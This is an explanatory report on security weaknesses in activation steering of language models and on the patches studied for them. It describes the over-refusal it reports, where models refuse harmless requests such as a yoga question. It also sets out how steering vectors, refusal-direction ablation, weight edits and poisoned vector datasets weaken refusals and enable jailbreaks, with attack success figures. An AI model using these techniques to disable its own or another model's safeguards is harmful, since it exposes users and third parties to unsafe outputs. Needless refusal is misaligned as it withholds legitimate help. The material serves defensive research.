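# Security flaws in activation steering of language models, and how they are patched

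## How activation steering works and who could attack it

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while the model is running. Someone first finds a vector (a list of numbers) that corresponds to a trait, such as cheerfulness or answering in bullet points. The software that runs the model then adds this vector to the model's internal state as it processes text. This doesn't change the prompt or the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, so removing the vector restores the original model.

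Activation steering takes little compute, and people can share steering vectors as small files. It creates a security problem because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on the same internal state that steering changes. A vector meant to change the formatting of an answer can also change whether the model refuses.

### What happens inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as two additions, where x is one token's vector at the start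 of a layer:

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

In GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, each of these vectors has 1,600 numbers, and there is one vector per token at each layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the raw numbers as opaque to human readers and presents a separate pair of models trained to translate them into sentences. Steering doesn't need a translation. It relies only on layers passing information along by addition, which lets outside software add something too.

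The neurons in a model's MLPs do much the same. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector with a gate, because it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the context activates it. An ordinary steering vector has no gate, so it is added whether the user asks for a soup recipe or for help with a crime.

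### The steering formula

At a chosen layer, the software replaces each activation h with a new one:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A larger α steers the model more strongly towards the trait, and a negative α steers it towards the opposite trait.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They took the difference between GPT-2-XL's activations on the word "weddings" and on a blank text, then added it to the model's activations while it wrote about other things. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. The effect depended strongly on the layer. It was already present at the first layer, peaked at the sixth, and then weakened.

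Researchers also differ over which tokens receive the vector. Turner and colleagues add it at some positions in the text, and Arditi and colleagues add it at all of them. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, add it only while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates the answer. Because of these differences, and because the vectors themselves differ in length, a strength of 2 in one paper is not equivalent to a strength of 2 in another.

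Changing the strength of a steering vector can change which task it steers a model towards, not only how strongly it steers. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so they may be rare among those computed in the usual way. Still, the result of a safety test at one strength may not hold at another, so it makes sense to test the model with the vector, layer and strength that its operator deploys.

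### Computing the vector

The simplest recipe takes one pair of texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the activations of the second from those of the first. With a single pair, though, the result also contains whatever else happens to differ between the two texts. The usual remedy is to collect many contrastive pairs and take a difference of means:

v = (average activation on texts with the trait) − (average activation on texts without it)

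In contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used version, the texts are multiple-choice questions with an answer attached. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two texts in a pair are identical up to the final answer letter, and that the activations come from that letter's position. In principle, everything before the letter cancels out.

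For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers and the trait is answering in bullet points. Two prompts that ask for bullets give the activations (3, 4) and (5, 2). The same prompts without that request give (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 2), and their difference is v = (3, 1). If a new token has the activation (1, 2), steering at strength 2 moves it to (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 1) = (7, 4).

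The two pairs give the differences (3, 3) and (3, −1), which match in the first number but not the second. Averaging keeps what the pairs share and shrinks what is specific to each, which is why people use dozens or hundreds of pairs. This works as long as the pair-specific parts are random. If someone has chosen the texts so that those parts all point the same way, they remain in the average.

### The refusal direction

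To say how far two vectors point the same way, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies matching entries and sums the results, and |a| is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It depends only on the vectors' directions.

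The vector that matters most for security is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues computed it for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Normally these models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers subtracted each activation's component along the refusal direction, the models refused far less often and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

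In the toy case, the refusal direction is r = (−1, 3), and the dot product of a token's activation with r roughly measures how much the activation inclines the model to refuse. The table compares the vector from both pairs with the vector from the second pair alone, each at strength 2.

| Steering vector | Cosine with r | Activation after steering | Dot product with r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (1, 2) | 5 |
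| (3, 1), from both pairs | 0 | (7, 4) | 5 |
| (3, −1), from the second pair only | −0.6 | (7, 0) | −7 |

Both vectors push equally hard towards bullet points, but one also reverses the model's inclination to refuse, which the other leaves unchanged. The bullet points would not reveal this difference. Published audits differ on whether this kind of overlap explains why steering weakens refusals in full-sized models.

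*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* argues that one direction controls refusal, but later work reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, complicates that claim. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and reported that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. If these findings hold, a patch that guards a single direction may leave others open to attack.

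Some steering vectors come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of contrastive pairs. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and people can often name what a feature represents, such as formal writing or marine life. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a tool that lets users turn SAE features up or down in Llama-3-8B. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.

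### Measuring an attack

A jailbreak is a prompt or an intervention that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

Papers differ in how they decide which answers count as successful attacks. The crudest method looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treats everything else as compliance. This can overcount successes, because steering too strongly makes a model produce incoherent text, which contains no refusal phrase. Li and colleagues had a language model sort the answers into safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible. Aidakhmetov and colleagues took a majority vote of three models, which they told to mark looping or incoherent text as safe. These differences make ASR figures hard to compare across papers, so a before-and-after difference within one paper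 is much firmer evidence.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send text and read the replies. In a white-box attack, the attacker can also inspect the model's weights and activations, as anyone can when the weights are public. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack, or adjusts it based on the target's responses. A patch that stops an old attack may fail against an adaptive one, so tests that include adaptive attacks are better evidence that a patch works.

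### Where steering came from and who uses it

Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a frozen model in 2022, but each vector needed its own optimisation run. Turner and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a subtraction, which improved results on practical tasks modestly. On Llama 3, their vector lowered a toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108 with a small loss of fluency, and on the older OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112 with a larger loss. Zou and colleagues (2023) then developed a broader set of methods for reading and changing activations, which they called representation engineering, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to a range of behaviours in Llama 2. Steering had been a method for adjusting style, but it became a security concern when the refusal direction was found later that year.

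Steering has since spread beyond research, mostly among people who run models on their own machines. Many of them use llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally, which calls steering vectors "control vectors". Its manual, as distributed by Debian, lists an option that loads one or more of these vectors from files. Hewitt's sums could matter when a user loads several at once. The project also includes *cvector-generator*, an example program for making new vectors. NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416* records a later update that added control vectors to the supported models that still lacked them, including Qwen3.5. The same options appear in *CLI Arguments and Flags*, the documentation of llamafile, which packages llama.cpp as a single executable file.

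Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosts ready-made vectors and has a label for them, "controlvector". *gemma-3-control-vectors*, by gghfez, offers a set for creative writing with Google's Gemma 3, including one that runs from optimism to nihilism. In one sample with the nihilism set too high, a request for an uplifting story produced one about a waitress trudging home from another dreary shift. *Vivy1*, a Hugging Face repository for the newer Gemma 4, had only 11 downloads in a month.

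Researchers also download vectors. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) took a vector from Hugging Face that makes Qwen3-1.7B answer in capitals and used it as an experimental baseline. A malicious supplier would exploit the trust involved in ordinary downloads like this. Aidakhmetov and colleagues list two open Python libraries, repeng and steering-vectors, that support computing, sharing and applying vectors. They also consider the ecosystem for sharing vectors small compared with the one for models.

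Goodfire launched Ember, a paid service that let customers steer Llama 3.3 70B through SAE features, and named Rakuten and Apollo Research among its users. Aidakhmetov and colleagues still list Ember as a current service, but Goodfire announced in a February 2026 notice on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, the company now advertises Silico as an environment for training and debugging models. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) describe a newer product from Guide Labs, a chatbot with a button that amplifies or suppresses chosen concepts. It has been open by invitation since June 2026.

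### Four attackers

What an attacker can do to a steered model depends on which part of the system the attacker can reach.

The least privileged attacker is a user who can only send prompts. This user benefits when the operator has installed a steering vector for a harmless purpose, such as reducing needless refusals, and the vector unintentionally makes jailbreaks easier, a weakness only the operator can fix. The user doesn't need to know the vector exists. The attack is black-box, but it can be adaptive, since the user can reword a prompt after each refusal.

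A malicious supplier of data or vectors acts earlier and needs no access to the victim's computer. The supplier publishes contrastive pairs, a finished vector or a recommended strength, and waits for someone to use them. If the model is open, the supplier can experiment on a private copy with full white-box access. Aidakhmetov and colleagues assume a fairly careful customer who recomputes the vector from the published texts, checks that the texts look natural, and tests whether harmless prompts get the advertised behaviour. They show that a dataset can hide a jailbreak and still pass all of these checks.

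Whoever controls the weights or the serving software has the most power. It may be an ordinary person running an open model at home, an employee, or an intruder on a company's servers. This attacker can add any vector at any strength and can delete whatever protections the operator placed around the model. One such protection is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. With its default system prompt in place, Llama-2 7B had an ASR of 22.6% in Arditi and colleagues' test of their attack, and without it 79.9%. (Qwen 7B hardly changed, at 79.2% and 74.8%, so the protection isn't dependable in any case.)

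Such an attacker doesn't have to run steering code. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights so that the model could no longer write anything along the refusal direction, which has the same effect as removing that direction from the activations at run time. In a harmless case from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small Qwen model better at mathematics by rewriting some of its weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that this edit amounts to activation steering with a strength that varies with the context. A check that looks only for steering vectors in the serving software would miss these weight edits.

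The last attacker writes text that an agent reads. An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, such as by searching the web or answering email. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or message, and the agent may follow them. The attacker has no account with the service and no access to the model, and the victim is the user. Steering matters here chiefly as a possible defence, since it might push the model away from obeying planted instructions.

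A supplier can also plant a weakness in a vector that a user later exploits through prompts, and the supplier and user may be the same person.

### What counts as a patch

In this report, a "patch" is any change to the data, the vector, the model or the release procedure that aims to fix a known weakness. This is broader than the usual software meaning, which is a replacement for faulty code, because the steering formula often works as intended and the weakness is a side effect.

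Developers can add harmful requests with refusals to the contrastive pairs, so that the resulting vector preserves refusal. They can also edit the vector through refusal projection, which removes its component along the refusal direction, or train the model further so that it resists or detects tampering. Finally, they can restrict what they release and who can use it. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* describes how, before launching Ember, the company removed features associated with harmful content, filtered inputs and outputs, and made safety researchers apply for access to the removed features. The suitable patch depends on the attacker, because filters on a hosted service can hinder someone who sends prompts but not someone who has a copy of the weights.

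A lower attack success rate (ASR) isn't enough to show that a patch works. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so testers also need to count refusals of harmless requests, as Li and colleagues do. Testers should also check that the vector still produces the trait it was meant to produce and that the ASR stays low when the attacker knows about the patch.

Software flaws normally receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue that vendors and administrators share. A web search found no CVE or formal vendor advisory about activation steering. Promptfoo's *Benign Steering Jailbreak Risk* has an identifier issued by Promptfoo, and the page states that it isn't a CVE. Like a CVE entry, it describes a weakness, in this case in steered models, and lists affected models. It also recommends that operators attack-test each steered configuration as a separate deployment.

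## Steering for helpfulness or JSON output that makes jailbreaks easier

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much steering for a harmless purpose helps the least privileged attacker, a user who can only send prompts. In its scenario, a developer computes the steering vector entirely from harmless text and offers the steered model as a service.

### Two vectors made from harmless data

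The first vector makes the model more compliant. Developers want this because chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Xiong and colleagues took 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday tasks, and paired each with two response openings, one that starts to refuse and one that starts to help. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activations vary most. For these pairs, that direction mostly separates refusing from helping, and the compliance vector is the direction pointed towards helping.

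The second vector makes the model answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Here the researchers used 400 questions in two versions, such as "List 3 fruits" with and without "in JSON format", and took the difference of means at the prompt's last token. The strength isn't fixed in this case. If u is the vector scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average of h · u over the prompts that ask for JSON, the software adds this to each activation h:

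(z̄ − h · u) u

The addition sets the activation's component along u to the average for JSON prompts, whatever it was before.

Xiong and colleagues tested both vectors on three open chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. They measured the benefits on 100 harmless prompts per vector and the harm on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. They sent each harmful request both as written and through Composition-of-Principles (CoP), an automated attack that keeps rewording a request based on the target's replies.

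| Model | Vector | Benefit on harmless prompts | ASR, requests as written | ASR under CoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Compliance | Refusals 9% → 6% | 0% → 16% | 77% → 94.25% |
| Llama-2-7B | JSON | Valid JSON 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% | 77% → 88.75% |
| Llama-3-8B | Compliance | Refusals 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% | 71% → 81.25% |
| Llama-3-8B | JSON | Valid JSON 63% → 69% | 2% → 20% | 71% → 79.5% |
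| Gemma-7B | Compliance | Refusals 18% → 1% | 3.25% → 25.5% | 71% → 93.5% |
| Gemma-7B | JSON | Valid JSON 69% → 81% | 3.25% → 15.5% | 71% → 90.25% |

Compliance steering had the worst trade-off on Llama-3-8B, where it prevented two refusals per 100 harmless prompts but raised the ASR from 2% to 38.5% without any attack. On Llama-2-7B, steering raised CoP's success rate from 77% to about 94% (Xiong and colleagues round it to 95% in their text), so the attack's failure rate fell by about three-quarters, from 23% to under 6%. The JSON vector did less damage, but its effect is more surprising because a formatting preference has no obvious connection with safety.

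The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. On SorryBench, another set of harmful prompts, unsteered Llama-3-8B refused 25% of the time according to one automated judge and 86% according to a second. Compliance steering lowered the first figure to 11% and the second to 30%. JSON steering lowered refusals by only three to five points across the three models, according to the second judge. The choice of steering strength may also have inflated the compliance results. According to the appendix, Xiong and colleagues looked for a strength that kept refusals low on harmful SorryBench questions without lowering the quality of ordinary answers. A developer trying to reduce over-refusal would have counted refusals of harmless prompts instead, and might have chosen a weaker setting.

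The effect also appeared in smaller tests with other attacks and models. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, compliance steering raised the success rate of PAIR, another automated rewording attack, from 10% to 20%, and that of its extension TAP from 20% to 34%. JSON steering added only two successes for PAIR and three for TAP, which could be chance. Compliance steering also raised CoP's success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI, from 62% to 84%, again on 50 requests. A Llama-3 model hardened with circuit breakers also became easier to attack. The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, and reports that they weaken refusals too.

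### The first few tokens

Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the start of the answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those already written, so the probability of a whole answer splits into two factors:

P(answer | request) = P(first k tokens | request) × P(the rest | request, first k tokens)

The first factor is the answer's opening words. Once an answer has begun with "Sorry, I can't", the model nearly always goes on refusing, and once it has begun with "Sure, here is", it tends to go on helping. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training mainly affects this short opening and changes the rest of the answer much less. If so, a steering vector can weaken refusals by making a different opening more likely, without removing anything the model learned about harm. The compliance vector does this directly, and the JSON vector does it by making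 the answer start with a data structure instead of an apology.

To check this, the researchers compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models along 125 harmful answers written by a third model. For both vectors, the gap was largest at the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the comparison shows where the models differ without showing whether that difference causes the harmful answers. A vector computed from contrasting openings would be expected to change openings in any case. A more direct test would be to force the steered model to begin with a refusal and count how often it still went on to help.

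### A threshold that requests can slip under

The second part of the explanation concerns the activations on the request itself. Xiong and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier can tell harmful from harmless prompts at every layer of Llama-3-8B. They therefore picture refusal as a threshold on a score w · h, where h is the activation and w is a direction that points towards "harmful". Steering changes the score to

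w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The shift α(w · v) is the same for every request if the strength α is fixed. When the shift is negative, the model represents every request as less harmful.

Suppose w = (2, 1) and the model refuses whenever the score is above 5. A plainly worded harmful request has the activation (3, 2) and scores 8, while a disguised version has the activation (2, 2) and scores 6, so the unsteered model refuses both. The developer then adds v = (1, −3) at strength 2. Since w · v = 2 − 3 = −1, both scores drop by 2. The model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 6, but answers the disguised one, which scores 4.

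The disguise and the vector each lowered the score by 2, and neither would have been enough alone. A developer who tested only the plain request would have seen no change. In the real models, many plain requests also got through, so for those the vector alone must have lowered the score by more than the whole margin.

To support this picture, Xiong and colleagues plotted activations with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat map and keeps neighbours together where possible. At a late layer, 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side of the map under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. They caution that the map is only illustrative, and their results support this, since the two vectors moved nearly the same share of points but produced ASRs of 38.5% and 20%. Measuring w · v in the full activation space would be more informative. Li and colleagues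 made a related measurement and attribute the effect to overlap between steering vectors and the model's refusal behaviour.

### Putting refusals back into the vector

Xiong and colleagues also tried a patch, STEER-BIND, which changes only the data used to extract the compliance vector. They replaced the 100 harmless instructions with 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested it only on Llama-3-8B, in a separate run whose baselines differ slightly from those above.

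| Llama-3-8B | Harmless prompts refused | ASR, requests as written | ASR under CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance vector | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| STEER-BIND | 1% | 5% | 76% |

STEER-BIND removed nearly all of the added risk on requests as written. Under CoP, it lowered the ASR only from 93% to 76%, but the unsteered model was already at 73%, so most of the remaining risk came from the model rather than the vector. STEER-BIND can undo the side effect of steering, but it can't make a model robust if it was already vulnerable without steering.

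It is harder to judge whether the patch keeps the benefit of steering, because Llama-3-8B refused only two of 100 harmless prompts to begin with, which left almost nothing to improve. Gemma-7B would have been a better test because it refused 18.

Other researchers correct the finished vector. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start from an ordinary steering vector v₀ and adjust it, keeping its length fixed, to make this sum small:

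|z(v) − z(v₀)|² on harmless prompts + λ |z(v) − z(0)|² on harmful prompts

Here z(v) is the activation at a later layer when the model runs with vector v, z(0) is the same activation without steering, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The new vector should therefore have the same effect as the old one on harmless prompts and no effect on harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0%, and the adjusted vector brought it back to about the unsteered level. Refusal projection did worse, as it didn't fully restore safety on Qwen and weakened the intended trait on Llama-3.1-8B.

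Aravindan and colleagues used only HarmBench's direct requests, however, so their result doesn't cover jailbreaks. Developers must also repeat the optimisation for every new vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports that removing a single component from a vector restores much of the lost safety, including against types of attack that weren't used to find that component.

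### Passing the plain test and failing the jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested the idea behind STEER-BIND more broadly. They used five methods to compute vectors to reduce over-refusal in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and included harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples. One of the methods also removes the vector's component along a direction for justified refusals, much like refusal projection does.

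They tested each steered model on general knowledge and mathematics, on plain harmful requests, and on 2,500 jailbreak attempts, made by putting each of 25 known jailbreak prompts before each of 100 harmful requests. The safety scores came from Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful text.

Most of the steered models would have passed an ordinary safety review. On plain harmful requests, their safety scores changed by between −10 and +5 points out of 100, and general abilities mostly held up. Under jailbreaks the score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. With a difference-of-means vector, for example, Llama-3.1-8B went from 97 to 93 on plain requests but from 55 to 27 on jailbreaks. The method with the projection step lost 25 points on that model. (Goyal and Daumé's text quotes relative drops, so the 55% it gives for the worst case is the 30-point fall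 from 55 to 25.)

Their explanation resembles the worked example above. When they plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt attached lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that pushes the harmless region towards compliance therefore also pushes the jailbreak requests towards it. Including plain harmful requests in the training data does little to prevent this, because their activations lie elsewhere.

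STEER-BIND's near-complete recovery under CoP looks less reliable given these results, because it was shown on only one model and a similar precaution failed on four. The two studies used different attacks, data and models, so they don't directly contradict each other. The obvious next step is to add jailbreaks to the training data, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new attacks. They also found the same pattern outside safety, where steering a model to rely on the documents in its prompt made it easier to mislead with irrelevant ones.

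### Steering only when a check is met

The patches so far still add the same vector to every prompt. Conditional steering applies it only when the activations pass a check. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the method, known as CAST. (Xiong and colleagues borrowed its recipe for their compliance vector, but left out the check.)

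CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, usually for refusal. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests, and comes from contrasting prompts of that kind with others. The software projects the activation h onto c, which keeps only the part of h along c, and computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection. Then

h′ = h + f αv

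where f is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. For example, let c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5. A prompt with the activation (4, 3) has the projection (4, 0) and a similarity of 0.8, so the software steers. A prompt with the activation (1, 4) has a similarity of about 0.24, and the software leaves it alone. In practice Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through a function that flattens large values, and they search automatically for the best layer and threshold. At some layers the check works the other way round, with a similarity below the threshold triggering the steering.

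A developer could use such a check to add a refusal vector when a request looks harmful, or to withhold a compliance vector when it does. If an attacker fools the check in the first arrangement, the model behaves as if unsteered. In the second, the compliance vector stays on, and the model is easier to jailbreak than it would be without steering. The published tests described here cover the first arrangement, where fooling the check does less harm.

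Even so, disguised requests often get past the check. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested CAST against seven kinds of jailbreak and measured the share of attacks each model resisted. With CAST, the average rose from 41% to 42% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 30% to 34% on Gemma-2-9B, and from 45% to 63% on Llama-3.1-8B. (The 45% is calculated from the seven individual scores, which don't match the printed average of 38%.) All three models resisted 0% of attacks written in cipher, with or without CAST. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned CAST as carefully as its inventors would, but a cipher could plausibly defeat a check that looks for activations like those of ordinary harmful prompts.

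A check can also trigger too often. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered, then generated 19 variants of each, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. They also wrote ten harmless neighbours for each prompt, which share its wording or structure but not its purpose. The table gives the results without steering, with a refusal vector always on, and with CAST.

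| Model | Harmful versions refused: unsteered / always on / CAST | Harmless neighbours not refused: unsteered / always on / CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% / 95.6% / 82.5% | 98.6% / 66.8% / 82.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2% / 89.9% / 67.5% | 99.2% / 63.2% / 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% / 88.4% / 81.5% | 97.1% / 47.8% / 70.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% / 87.1% / 58.5% | 98.8% / 28.4% / 76.8% |

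The check helps, because CAST lets through many harmless prompts that constant steering would block. But it also misses more harmful ones, and with CAST, Llama-3.1-8B still refuses 29% of the harmless neighbours, compared with 3% without steering. A standard benchmark would not have revealed this, since the same model lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) criticises thresholds like CAST's as heuristics without a theoretical basis. It replaces the on-off check with a learned matrix that multiplies the activation to produce the steering vector. This vector is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. In Canesse and colleagues' tests, AlphaSteer beat CAST on both measures on all four models, but it lowered MMLU scores more, by about ten points on two of them.

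None of these experiments used an attack designed specifically against CAST's check. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It attacked a related detect-then-steer defence with knowledge of its design, and raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from a reported 0% to as much as 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% with the steering added. Conditional steering may well reduce accidental damage, but it has not been shown to resist an attacker who knows how it works.

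### Testing the steered model before release

Like Promptfoo, Xiong and colleagues recommend attack-testing each steered model before release. They also recommend testing the unsteered model for comparison, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. This patches the release procedure, and it works only if the tests resemble real attacks. After compliance steering, GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to three of 50 plain harmful requests, compared with none before steering. Under CoP attacks, the same vector added 11 successes, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have underestimated the risk.

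Comparing against the unsteered model separates the vector's effect from weaknesses the model already had. Without this comparison, STEER-BIND's 76% under attack would look like a failed patch, though the vector accounts for only about three points of it. The harmless test prompts should include some that resemble harmful ones, because CAST needlessly refused prompts of that kind. Steering aimed at one safety behaviour can also change others. *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls this entanglement and offers a framework for measuring it.

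## Two audits that disagree about why steering weakens refusals

Developers could spend less time attack-testing steered models if they could tell from a steering vector alone whether it would weaken refusals. Li and colleagues argue that they largely can, because the damage depends on how far the vector points against the refusal direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found vectors that weaken refusals without pointing against that direction. The disagreement matters for patching because refusal projection can only remove damage that lies along the refusal direction.

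### Nine traits and one refusal direction

Li and colleagues computed CAA vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-awareness, hallucination and opposition to LGBTQ rights. None is explicitly about refusing. They used the vectors to steer Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent each model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates. One template, prefix injection, requires the model to begin with an agreeable sentence, and the other, refusal suppression, forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

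Steering usually changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 15 points when requests were used as written. When they were put in a template, steering often raised the ASR by more than 30 points, and the most extreme changes were +57 and −50 points. A vector's effect was hard to predict from the name of its trait. Steering toward sycophancy made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but so did steering toward self-awareness. Steering toward coordination with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

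This fits the threshold picture from the compliance and JSON experiments, where steering shifts the score w · h by α(w · v), which changes sign with α. Li and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction r could play the part of w. They first summarised each vector's effect as a slope, the change in ASR per unit of strength:

slope = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3

Then, for each model, they fitted a straight line through nine points, one per vector:

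slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r) + error

A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing against refusal raise the ASR. R² is the share of the variation in slopes that the line accounts for, from 0 (the cosine doesn't help predict the slope) to 1 (every point lies on the line).

| Model | γ₁, prefix injection | R², prefix injection | R², requests as written | R², refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.46 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
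| Llama-2-7B | −36.52 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-7B | −82.12 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −125.19 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −180.71 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −193.40 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

For Qwen2.5-32B under prefix injection, a 0.1 lower cosine goes with about 19 more points of ASR per unit of strength. R² under prefix injection is at least 0.85 in every model except the smallest, which still shows the link in the other two conditions. With only nine data points, one or two extreme vectors can produce a high R², but the pattern recurs across so many models and conditions that chance is an unlikely explanation.

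Li and colleagues take the larger magnitude of γ₁ in larger models as a sign that those models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. This inference is less secure, because the cosine ignores vector length. If the steering vectors from larger models are longer, the same steering strength changes the activations more, and that alone would make the fitted line steeper.

The overlap also affected harmless requests. The self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, reduced false refusals in the Qwen models as its strength grew. The vector against LGBTQ rights points towards refusal and sharply increased false refusals. So a vector that makes a model harder to jailbreak may do it by making the model refuse too much.

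### Refusal projection

If the overlap causes the damage, removing it from the vector should undo the damage. Any steering vector v can be split into a part along r and a remainder w at right angles to r:

v = c r + w, where w · r = 0

Taking the dot product of both sides with r gives v · r = c (r · r). If r has length 1, then r · r = 1 and c = v · r, so

w = v − (v · r) r

The developer then steers with w instead of v. For any strength α, (h + αw) · r = h · r, so the patched vector leaves the activation's component along r unchanged at the layer where the software adds it.

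In the earlier bullet-point example, the contaminated vector was (3, −1) and the refusal direction was (−1, 3). Scaled to length 1, the refusal direction is about (−0.32, 0.95). The dot product v · r is then about −1.90, the part along r is (0.6, −1.8), and

w = (3, −1) − (0.6, −1.8) = (2.4, 0.8)

Steering the token (1, 2) at strength 2 now gives (5.8, 3.6). Its dot product with (−1, 3) is 5, the same as without steering, while the contaminated vector lowered it to −7. The patch also reduces the intended push towards bullet points from 3 to 2.4. Scaling w to the original vector's length gives (3, 1), the clean vector from both pairs, but only because the example has two dimensions. In a real model, projection removes one direction out of thousands and leaves any other contamination in place.

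The attack by Arditi and colleagues uses nearly the same formula as the patch, but applies it to the model's own activations. The patch changes only the steering vector and does not change the model's refusal signal.

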